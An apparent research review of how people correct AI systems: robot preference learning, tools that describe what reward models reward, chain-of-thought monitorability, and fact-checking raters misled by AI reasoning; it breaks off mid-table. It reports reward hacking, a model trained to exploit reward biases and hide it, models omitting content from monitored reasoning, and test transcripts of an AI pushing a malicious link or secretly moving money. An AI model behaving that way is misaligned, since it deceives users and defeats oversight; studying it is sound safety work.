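The robot also uses its diagnosis of what the first demonstrations neglected to set its initial beliefs about the weights, before it asks any questions. If it started from the weights it inferred from those demonstrations, as it normally would, the weight for a neglected feature would be misleading, and the robot would have to use its first few questions to correct it.

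Merker and colleagues replace this starting point with an "informed prior", which treats three groups of features differently. For features the person taught well, the robot keeps both its estimate and its confidence. For underspecified features, it discards what it inferred and starts again without favoring any weight. For features that seem irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, it assumes a weight near zero. Its confidence in this assumption increases with the number of times, out of ten queries, that a language model labels the feature irrelevant.

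The robot then picks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Most of that uncertainty now concerns the underspecified features, so the robot tends to show paths that differ on those features.

In simulation, the robot with the informed prior scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, which suggests that much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features. The researchers also ran some of the learned paths on a real arm carrying a knife in a kitchen. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to a cat, the standard method still moved the knife much closer to the cat than the informed prior did after ten questions.

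The drawback is that the robot can discard good evidence. If it wrongly decides that someone neglected to teach it about the table, it starts out worse than it needed to and has to relearn that feature from their choices.

### Twelve people and four versions of the robot

Merker and colleagues had twelve people each use four versions of the robot: one with neither the informed prior nor the explanation, one with only the prior, one with only the explanation, and one with both. In each question, people watched two simulated paths for carrying a mug of coffee across a table and chose the better one. With each version, they answered ten of these questions for a robot that had learned too little about distance to the laptop and ten for one that had learned too little about distance to a person.

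Both the prior (F = 126.68, p < 0.001) and the explanation (F = 71.92, p < 0.001) led to statistically significant improvements in the reward function the robot had learned by the tenth question. F compares the difference between conditions with how much that difference varies from person to person, so these values mean the gains were very consistent, though not necessarily large. Each alone helped by a similar amount, and together they helped by more than the sum of their separate effects (F = 15.33, p = 0.002). That makes sense, because a question about the laptop teaches the robot more if the person is looking at the laptop.

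This supports explanations more strongly than the same team's demonstration study did, because the explanation helped even without the other change. But in their method, adding the sentence also changes how the robot interprets each answer, which affects the questions it picks. The experiment didn't separate these effects. With demonstrations, naming a feature no longer helped when the robot learned from them in the ordinary way, and the same might be true of choices. A simple test would be to show everyone the same pairs of paths, with and without the sentence, and count how often they choose the path that is better on the named feature.

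| | Neither | Prior only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 24.7 | 25.1 | 17.6 | 17.2 |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

The explanation reduced workload by about seven points (p = 0.002). It also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and helped people understand the purpose of the questions (p = 0.026). The prior had no significant effect on any of these measures, so people apparently didn't notice that the robot was asking better questions.

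The explanation didn't significantly improve people's sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113). The researchers measured this by asking whether the questions covered important parts of the task or were wasted on things that didn't matter. People also didn't significantly prefer the versions with an explanation (p = 0.231), although those versions had better average ranks. One participant said it was "definitely easier to teach the robot" when they knew what it was unclear about. Another said they "liked balancing" the features themselves.

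Choosing also took less physical effort than demonstrating. On the same scale from 0 to 100, people who chose rated the physical demand at 3.8, while those who had moved the arm by hand in Merker and colleagues' earlier study rated it at 31.7. Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

As in that study, the robot always named the right feature, and the experimenters told everyone the four goals. The faulty demonstrations came from a simulated teacher. The researchers chose the "true" weights and showed people three good paths as a guide. The scores therefore measure how well people conveyed the researchers' priorities. Participants who followed their own view of how much spilled coffee a safer laptop was worth could only have lowered their scores.

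### What narrowed attention costs

An income model gives people a prediction they can accept, but this robot doesn't recommend either path. People may still stop noticing anything the robot doesn't mention. A person who has agreed to judge only the distance to the laptop might choose a path that tips the mug over.

Merker and colleagues' simulations show how this can slow learning. When the demonstrations had neglected two features, adding explanations to the informed prior made little difference. When they had neglected only one, the robot's score peaked after a few questions and then fell. The results were worse with the standard prior, where the robot that gave explanations levelled off at a lower score than the one that didn't, whether the demonstrations had neglected one feature or two.

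This happens because the robot learns about the named feature but not how to balance it against the others. When two paths differ clearly in their distance from the laptop, someone judging distance alone will choose the farther one almost every time, however much they care about spills. The robot becomes surer that distance matters and gives it more weight. In this model, the squares of all the weights can't add up to more than 1, so the other weights have to shrink. If the weight on distance rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the maximum for any other weight falls from 0.8 to 0.31. The robot might then tilt the mug to gain a few more centimetres from the laptop, although the original demonstrations had taught it to keep the mug upright.

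With the standard prior, the demonstrations may also leave the robot with accidental weights on irrelevant things such as the apple. People who look only at the laptop give it no evidence for changing those weights.

Unlike in the simulation, the explanation helped the 12 participants even with the standard prior. One likely reason is that the simulated people attended equally to every feature unless told otherwise, so they had little to gain from being told where to look. Real people comparing two moving arms on four goals probably can't keep track of everything. The simulation could therefore show the drawback of narrow attention but not its main benefit. The participants also answered only ten questions, which may have been too few for the drawback to appear.

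Some of them seem to have noticed the problem anyway. One wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, which is what the robot fails to learn when people ignore the other features completely.

Merker and colleagues suggest having people consider more features as the robot becomes more certain about the named one. The simplest version would be to remove the sentence naming the feature after the first few questions and let people weigh everything again. But the robot would have to decide when to do this, and changing the instructions partway through might make the questions harder to answer. The researchers haven't yet tested this with people.

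## Written descriptions of what a language model is being rewarded for

Merker and colleagues' robot could name the feature it was unsure about because the researchers had given it a short list of features. Nobody writes such a list for a chatbot, but researchers have recently built tools that work out what a chatbot's training rewards and describe it in words. Programs have used these descriptions to repair the reward, but no controlled study seems to have tested whether the descriptions help people correct a chatbot. The closest study, on films and moral dilemmas, had mixed results.

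### Why the objective has to be inferred

A chatbot's reward model is usually another language model, retrained on people's choices between pairs of responses to give each response a single score. Further training then teaches the chatbot to write responses that score highly. As with the robot's paths, the gap between two scores gives the chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, which is 73% for a one-point gap and 95% for a three-point gap.

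The robot's score was a weighted sum of a few named features, so anyone could read its objective from the weights. A chatbot's reward model has billions of weights, and none of them stands for "polite" or "correct". People's choices don't reveal the objective either, because if the chosen response was longer, friendlier and more accurate, the choice doesn't show which of these mattered. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that two options may differ in thousands of ways, and that the standard method treats all of these differences as equally plausible reasons for the choice.

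Some of the objective comes from pretraining rather than from those choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the values of ten leading reward models depended partly on the language model each had started from.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that another leading reward model often favoured responses with redundant spacing or made-up content.

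### Testing a description by editing the response

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's scores. The explainer takes a prompt and two responses, with the higher-scoring one marked, and writes short descriptions of behaviour that might account for the gap. It first learns by imitating descriptions from GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model.

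Another language model then tests each description by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the description is right, the first edit should raise the reward model's score and the second should lower it. The researchers pair descriptions that pass both tests with an equal number that don't, and train the explainer to make the passing ones more probable.

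In one example, the prompt was "Why can cattle fly?" and the explainer suggested that the reward model favours a response that "directly answers the question before providing additional context".

| Edit | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse response | 0.30 | 3.03 |
| Move the answer to the end of the explanation in the better response | 7.06 | 5.75 |

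The description passes both tests. The first edit raises the reward model's score enough to predict that people would prefer the new version 94% of the time. But the original response was muddled and implied that cattle have wings, so some of the gain may have come from making the answer clear and correct. The second edit is a cleaner test because it keeps the same answer and mainly changes its position. Its effect was only about half as large.

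The researchers tested the explainer on 300 new pairs of responses for each of three reward models, with three descriptions per pair. Between 38% and 48% of the descriptions passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the language model used as the explainer. Before the explainer learned from the edits, 25% to 40% passed. The pass rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes.

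Learning from the edits clearly helped, but more than half of the descriptions still failed at least one test. Some of the descriptions that failed may have been right, since a clumsy edit can change the score for other reasons.

### How a plausible description can mislead a careful reviewer

A description is faithful if the behaviour it names drives the score, but an unfaithful description can still match the reward model's choices. Suppose a reward model gives 0.01 points per word and nothing for headings, and that responses with headings average 400 words while those without average 200. Responses with headings would then score two points higher on average. The description "The model rewards headings" would predict most of the model's choices, even though adding headings to a response wouldn't change its score.

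A careful reviewer who thinks chatbots overuse headings might respond by writing 100 comparisons in which plain text beats headings, with lengths kept equal for fairness. The reward model would learn to penalise headings, which it had never favoured, and would still favour long answers. A reviewer who likes headings would approve the model unchanged. Without the description, either reviewer might have read some high-scoring responses and noticed the padding.

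In RewardExplainer's results for one reward model, a language model given only a description picked the higher-scoring response 92% of the time, but only 48% of the descriptions passed both edits. A description can do well on the first measure just by naming a real difference between the responses. The robot experiments didn't have this problem, because the robot always named the right feature.

A faithful description can also omit what matters most. Another of the researchers' examples asks for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. Both responses are wrong, but the one that works through the steps to reach 24 scores higher than the one that gives only the answer 4. The explainer described the reward model as favouring step-by-step explanations, and this description passed both tests. A reviewer who read only the description would probably be pleased with the reward model, since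 showing the steps is usually good practice.

### Describing the choices people made

Other tools describe the preference data, the recorded choices that a reward model learns from. An early one, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), compresses the choices into written principles. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for recurring differences between responses without specifying them in advance.

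Their method turns each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. Another language model uses that description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the labels correlate with the feature. They then estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

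Holding length constant would catch the mistake about headings, but not a similar mistake about a property nobody had measured. The check shows that the words fit the feature, but it doesn't test whether the feature caused anyone's choice. Movva and colleagues call their descriptions incomplete and correlational, and treat them as a starting point for looking at the data. The features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance, so the descriptions miss a fair amount of what predicts people's choices.

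The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. On LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were for toxic content. Jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely in a dataset from paid annotators, so developers who mix such datasets may be combining conflicting preferences.

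The method also shows which preferences can't be learned from a dataset. If the two responses in every pair are equally formal, people's choices don't show how formal they want responses to be. This is the same problem as the robot's underspecified features, except that a developer can detect it before paying anyone to choose.

A reader could easily misuse an accurate description. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. A reviewer who hadn't read them might have concluded that the annotators didn't care about the environment and reversed their choices, which would have taught the reward model to favour answers that bring up sustainability for no reason.

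### Repairs made by programs

Movva and colleagues used the finding about refusals to correct the LMArena data. They had a program reverse the choice in up to 1,000 comparisons where that feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other abilities didn't get worse.

People made one decision, that the preference against refusals was harmful, and the program applied it 1,000 times. This is perhaps the best evidence in this area that an explanation leads to a more precise correction. But nobody tried to repair the data without the description. A developer might have thought to search for refusals anyway, because earlier work had already found that training on LMArena data made models less safe.

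RewardExplainer's repair involved even less human judgment. From 50 pairs of responses, the researchers identified six ways in which a response could gain points without getting better, such as padding, more formal wording and unearned confidence. A language model did much of the sorting, and the researchers checked its work. GPT-4o then rewrote the losing responses in existing human comparisons to include one of these tricks, while the winning responses stayed the same. Training on the new comparisons teaches the reward model that the trick shouldn't win. The researchers compared this with training on the same number of ordinary comparisons, using a test of whether reward models fall for tricks of this kind:

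| Reward model | Score before repair | After ordinary comparisons | After targeted comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary comparisons account for 60% to 71% of each gain. Targeting the tricks added about three points for the first two models and less than half a point for the third. On a test of general ability, one model improved by 1.7 points and the other two lost 1.3 and 0.4 points.

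The study didn't test a repair based on tricks that people could have listed without the explainer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested a similar repair using biases that researchers had named in advance. Training on artificial comparisons cut average miscalibration, a measure of how far a model's preferences depart from people's, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The two studies' tests differ too much to say which list of biases was better, but a developer can make this kind of repair without an automatic description.

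Someone also has to decide which of the rewarded behaviours are faults. One of RewardExplainer's six tricks is adding a precise statement of uncertainty, which can be padding or something a good answer needs. *BA-DPO* (2026), which presents a method for removing annotators' biases from training, treats the distinction between bias and quality as a value judgment that can't be made from the data alone, and recommends involving the people affected. A description could help them make that judgment, but this wasn't tested in these repairs.

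### When people edit the descriptions themselves

Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct a model's inferences in words. In their study, 450 people made 20 choices about which action in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable, and 449 others made 20 choices about which film they would rather watch. For each topic, a language model had already identified ten dimensions on which the options differed, such as a film's emotional depth.

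A third of the participants only made choices. The others also saw what the model would infer from each choice about three of the dimensions, for instance that they love highly emotional films. Some could accept or remove each inference, and others could adjust it on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love" that started at the model's guess.

The program averages each person's responses into a target, t, for each dimension. It then looks for the weights, w, that minimise

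misfit to the choices + (λ/2) Σ w² + (μ/2) Σ (w − t)²

The first term is larger when the weights make the person's actual choices less probable. The second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards what the person said, more strongly when μ is larger. Setting μ to zero gives a model that ignores the edits. The researchers compared the two models for the same person, testing each on choices it hadn't learned from:

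| How people edited | Subject | Change in accuracy (points) | Preference for the edited model's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove | Dilemmas | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Five-step scale | Dilemmas | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Accept or remove | Films | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Five-step scale | Films | +2.6 | +1.37 |

The last column shows the average preference on a six-point scale, where positive numbers favour the model that used the edits. All four preferences and the three gains in accuracy were statistically significant. In the fourth case, people accepted or removed inferences about films, and they clearly preferred the summary of their tastes from the model that used these edits, even though it was no more accurate. This is worrying because developers who judged this kind of feedback by how much people liked the result would think it had worked.

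The edits helped less as the model saw more choices. The ten dimensions helped more than the edits did. For people who only made choices and never saw a description, a model restricted to those dimensions was 8.1 points more accurate on dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate on films than one restricted to ten random directions.

The comparison shows that the edits contained useful information, but not that seeing the model's inference improved people's feedback. Nobody rated the same dimensions on a blank form. People might have given equally useful ratings without seeing the inference, or better ones if seeing it anchored their ratings to the model's. The message sorter study has the same gap, because its explanations came with a new way to give feedback.

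Chatbot responses would probably be harder. The researchers also ran the first part of their method on them, without testing it on people, and 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation. For the other topics they tried, 10 to 15 dimensions captured 14% to 17%.

A better test would use a chatbot whose objective the researchers already know. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released one in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), trained to exploit reward models' biases and hide that it does so. Researchers could give some reviewers a true description of the objective, others a plausible false one and others none, then retrain a separate copy of the model on each group's corrections.

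### Correcting the reasoning a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so reviewers can correct the reasoning too. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, called this a unique opportunity for AI safety because people can check the reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The opportunity is also fragile, because the written reasoning is informative only if the model needs it to reach its answer.

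Models seem to need written reasoning less and less. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a recent model that solved mathematics problems without writing any working. The problems would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve ones that would take about six.

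Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also studied models' ability to work without written reasoning and to control what their written reasoning contains. It predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

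This weakens the link between a reviewer's correction and its effect. When a radiologist marks a region of an X-ray, Ross and colleagues' penalty acts on how much the classifier's answer actually depends on those pixels. But marking a sentence of written reasoning as wrong may only teach the model to write a different sentence. If the reviewer's approval is the reward, the model may learn to write reasoning that persuades people, just as it can learn to write persuasive answers.

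RewardExplainer's test could be adapted to check whether a step in the model's reasoning affects its answer. A program could change or delete the step, have the model continue from there, and compare the answers. If the answer stays the same, correcting that step probably won't fix it, although the model might have had another way of reaching the same conclusion.

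## Fact-checking raters shown different parts of an AI assistant's work

Reviewers can check a model's answer against a source even when they can't tell whether its written reasoning produced that answer. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much this helps by showing fact-checking raters different parts of the same AI assistant's work. Raters did best when they saw only the assistant's search results and the quotations it had selected. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better where the assistant was right but much worse where it was wrong. The quotations helped only modestly, and that benefit disappeared once raters had more practice.

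### The task and the assistant

The raters checked 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. They saw the user's question and the chatbot's whole answer but judged only one sentence. In an example written to resemble the real items, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three specially trained fact-checkers had also rated every sentence, and the researchers treated their majority rating as correct.

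The assistant was a version of Gemini trained on fact checks written by people. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, and a program confirms that they match the search results word for word.
4. It explains whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotations.
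5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is.

Raters who use the quotations still have to trust the assistant's selection to some extent, and they saw an on-screen warning that the evidence might be "untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant".

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs with that verdict became its confidence. If the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 runs, the confidence was 61%. These confidence scores matched the AI's actual accuracy fairly well.

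Jain and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, so the study can't show how much one would have learned from them.

### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 80.6%. People could still improve on the AI's accuracy by rating only the sentences where its confidence was low. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and left the other 280 sentences to people. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time (p = 0.006).

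The gain from this kind of routing is easy to calculate:

gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

The gain here is 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points, which brings the combined system to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on, so a new set might show a slightly smaller gain.

Routing also determines which of the AI's errors people can correct. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 111 of them were among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 or so were on sentences where it was confident, which nobody would check under this system. So even perfect raters would have brought the combined system only to about 93.5%.

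It also makes the assistant less reliable for the raters who use it. A rater who copied its verdict would be wrong about one time in eight over the whole set, but about four times in ten on the sentences raters receive. Ghai and colleagues had the same concern about active learning.

### Ten conditions

The researchers then ran ten experiments, each with a separate group of raters recruited through the online platform Prolific. One group had no assistance, one saw only the assistant's search results, and one saw the search results and the selected quotations. Six groups saw different combinations of the verdict, the confidence score, and the evidence with reasoning. The last group saw two complete fact checks that reached opposite verdicts.

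| What raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% |
| Two opposed fact checks | 64.9% |

These figures are averages of individual ratings, so they are lower than a majority vote would be. (The caption of one chart in the study gives the unassisted figure as 69.3%, but the text consistently gives 67.3%.)

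Only search results with evidence produced a significant improvement (p = 0.023). The six fuller displays all had slightly higher averages than no assistance, but none of the differences was significant. Showing raters the assistant's entire fact-check therefore did not clearly help them.

The result for evidence is not very strong either. With nine comparisons against the same baseline, there is up to about a one in five chance that at least one would produce a p-value this low by luck. Evidence did significantly better than a verdict with a confidence score (p = 0.043) and than the opposed fact checks (p = 0.003), but not significantly better than any other display. The case for showing evidence depends more on the separate results for the assistant's right and wrong verdicts.

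### Where the assistant was right and where it was wrong

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 84% to 86% | about 45% to 48% |

The last figure is an estimate, calculated from the 69.8% overall accuracy in the previous table. It is slightly worse than guessing, because the researchers scored every rating as either "accurate" or "inaccurate". Raters who could have caught most of the assistant's errors on their own missed more than half of them after reading its reasoning.

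This is over-reliance in the strict sense, and it was statistically significant when raters saw reasoning and a verdict, with or without a confidence score (p < 0.001 for both). Quoted evidence raised accuracy where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, but the change wasn't significant, so it is safe to conclude only that the evidence did no harm there.

It is less clear which part of the fuller displays caused the over-reliance. Showing a verdict with a confidence score led to significant over-reliance (p = 0.042). The displays with only a verdict or with no verdict did not, but some of them had estimated effects almost as large, with p-values close to the usual cutoff. A verdict alone may well be about as misleading as a verdict with a confidence score. Showing reasoning and a verdict together had by far the largest effect.

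One explanation is that the assistant was better at searching than at drawing conclusions. When its runs gave different answers about a sentence, it may have found the right web page and misread it. A rater who sees only the quotation can read it correctly, while one who also sees the assistant's fluent misreading has to notice the mistake and overrule it.

The raters knew that the assistant could be wrong, because the instructions told them to be critical of it and every verdict carried a warning. They were also encouraged to favour quality over speed. Jain and colleagues offered some raters double their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right. Among unassisted raters, this bonus raised accuracy on the sentences that the AI had got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049). But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw reasoning with a verdict still did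 significantly worse on these sentences than those without assistance (p < 0.001), so carelessness can't fully explain their errors.

Every form of assistance made raters slower. They took longest when they saw only search results, perhaps because they read the results more carefully, but seeing evidence also slowed them a lot. For a developer with a fixed number of rating hours, the extra six points might not justify collecting fewer labels.

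### Two arguments for opposite verdicts

Showing raters both sides might prevent over-reliance, since they can't simply defer to an assistant that contradicts itself. AI safety researchers have proposed this kind of debate to help people judge questions too hard for them alone. Two AIs argue for different answers, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

In Jain and colleagues' version, raters saw the assistant's best fact check for "accurate" beside its best one for "inaccurate". Raters did not significantly over-rely on the assistant, but they also relied on it less when it was right. Their overall accuracy of 64.9% was the lowest of the ten conditions, although not significantly lower than that of unassisted raters.

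This was a weak test of debate because the researchers hadn't trained the assistant to argue for a given side, neither fact check responded to the other, and raters couldn't ask questions. Raters also had twice as much text to read as in any other condition, so some may have ignored it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a more interactive design. People first recorded their own judgment of a factual claim. One copy of a language model then argued that the claim was true and another that it was false, both citing reference sources, and the person could question either one. A comparison group questioned a single AI adviser instead. As its title indicates, the paper is more favourable to debate, and so is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Questioning the debaters could make a real difference, because a person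 can ask about the one point in dispute instead of reading everything.

### Practice removed the benefit

In a further experiment, raters who saw search results and evidence rated the uncertain sentences. The combined system got 91.3% of all sentences right, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. If the same 280 sentences went to people, they must have been right on about 85% of them, up from 73.3% in the earlier experiment. Pooling several people's ratings probably explains part of the difference. Jain and colleagues suspect that practice also contributed, because all previous participants could take part again.

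A later wave of experiments supports that suspicion. By then, many raters had done this task before or similar ones for other teams. Unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, slightly better than the less practised group had done with evidence.

Evidence no longer gave a significant improvement. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now reduced accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). In the earlier wave, its good and bad effects had roughly cancelled out. Practised raters probably gained less from a correct verdict, since they would have reached it anyway, but a wrong one could still mislead them.

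| Who rated the uncertain sentences (later wave, majority votes) | Accuracy of the combined system |
|---|---|
| Unassisted raters | 90.3% |
| Raters with search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Raters with the fullest display | 88.9% |

All three figures are higher than the AI's 87.7%, so routing still helped even when assistance no longer did. But assistance with the fullest display made the system worse than it was without assistance.

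The researchers didn't assign people to different amounts of practice, so the better raters may have been more likely to come back. Either way, a display that helps one group of raters may not help another, or the same group a few months later. Practice improved accuracy more than most of the displays did, and raters who have learned to find good sources don't need the assistant to find them.

### Evidence and explanations in other checking tasks

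Evidence was also useful in other experiments, but the amount of harm from explanations varied. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Some had only the document, while others also had either passages retrieved from it or an explanation written by a language model. Both additions made people faster, but the explanations also made them rely more on the AI's answers, so they were worse at detecting wrong ones. Retrieved passages were a good compromise for simple checks. For more complex ones, people may do better with the whole document, presumably because a short passage can leave out context that changes its meaning.

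*Show me the evidence* (2026) studied fact-checking with an AI system that showed evidence beside its output instead of behind a link. This layout made participants engage substantially more with the sources, and they treated the evidence as most important whether or not they also had an explanation. They found explanations useful mainly as a sign of where the system might be unreliable. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this experiment, explanations didn't increase over-reliance. People often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

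That conflicts with Jain and colleagues' result, since their raters also had the evidence in front of them and still followed bad reasoning. The layout may have contributed, because their assistant's full output put the claims, explanations and verdict above the quotations, so a rater could reach a conclusion before getting to the evidence. The people in the other experiment may also have had easier items or a stronger habit of checking. Nobody seems to have varied only the order of evidence and reasoning, which would be a fairly cheap way to test whether layout matters.

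Showing a verdict can help even when people over-rely on it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing court cases in which the defendant never responded. The reviewer has to check whether the documents meet a list of legal requirements. Unassisted people were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. People who saw the AI's recommendations followed some wrong ones that unassisted people would have avoided, but they caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. On most requirements, they did better than the AI alone.

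It probably helped that the AI was better than people throughout this task, whereas Jain and colleagues' raters saw only items on which the AI was worse. It probably also helped that each recommendation concerned one requirement that people could check in the documents they were reviewing.

### Two candidate answers instead of one

Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, instead of a single verdict to accept or reject, might keep them thinking. It would also often show them the right answer even when the AI's first choice was wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on a much wider range of questions than fact-checking.

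The researchers assembled 1,886 items from nine sources. Some tested specialist knowledge or facts that people could look up, and others required reading a long story or judging whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The researchers dropped one source because GPT-5-mini, the small OpenAI model used in the study, got nearly everything in it right. On the remaining test items, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of unassisted people was right 49.9% of the time.

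They then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the items on which it was least confident. On the 122 of these items they kept for testing, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%.

| 122 hard items | Unassisted | With two candidate answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
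| AI wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (p = 0.213) |

Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the AI's answer was wrong, people still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time, and only 22% of those answers were right. People who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time.

Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition, because people did no worse on items the AI got wrong than they would have done unassisted, and may have done slightly better. The unassisted group got fewer than one in five of these items right, so bad suggestions could not lower accuracy much. Jain and colleagues' raters started at 61.5%, so a misleading display could lower their accuracy much more.

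The improvement also shrank, from 9.9 points to 3.3, when people voted. Majority-vote accuracy was 35.2% without help and 38.5% with it. Voting raised accuracy by almost seven points for unassisted people but barely changed it for assisted ones. Voting corrects mistakes only when people make different ones, and people who have read the same two suggestions tend to err in the same way. A developer who collects several ratings per item, as many do, would therefore see much less benefit than the 9.9 points measured for individuals.

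Showing people a second answer didn't make them weigh the two equally either. On some of the reasoning and science questions, the second suggestion was right, but people seemed to settle on the first. The suggestions worked best with long texts, where someone who had missed a detail in a story could use a suggested answer to go back and find it. They worked worst on tedious tasks, such as evaluating long chains of true-or-false statements, which a careful person could do unaided but could also avoid by accepting a suggestion.

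### Splitting a task until the question disappears

The same researchers also tried having the AI break each question into subtasks (almost nine on average), answer each one and give its confidence. People had to answer the subtasks on which the AI's confidence was below 80%, and could change its other answers. The AI then combined the subtask answers into a final answer. The researchers hoped people would spend their effort only where the AI was unsure.

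Showing raters different parts of the AI's work seemed to help when a question was a chain of separate facts. On questions that people could research online, the final answers were right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for unassisted majority votes, but that is a difference of only two questions out of 20. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%. Those questions required people to combine several technical constraints, and in some cases the AI had answered every subtask confidently and wrongly.

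The method did even worse on deception. It failed on all 17 items, which came from three sources. In one transcript, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The method's AI divided the transcript into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the method's AI produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all 14 itself with high confidence, so people didn't have to answer any. No subtask covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

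Unassisted people had detected some of this deception, although 17 items are too few to say how much better they were. The subtasks still show the cause of the failure. By dividing up the task, the AI also decided which questions people would consider. The researchers suggest telling the AI to include questions about the assistant's behaviour, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious parts highlighted.

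### A larger test of both methods

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried improved versions of both methods with 416 raters and 3,957 items, including deceptive messages, unsafe plans for household robots, and pairs of chatbot replies. In one method, raters now saw up to three candidate answers in random order, without the AI's confidence or any sign of which answer it ranked first. In the other, the AI now had to explain how each subtask related to the overall question.

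| Majority votes | Three candidate answers | Divided into subtasks |
|---|---|---|
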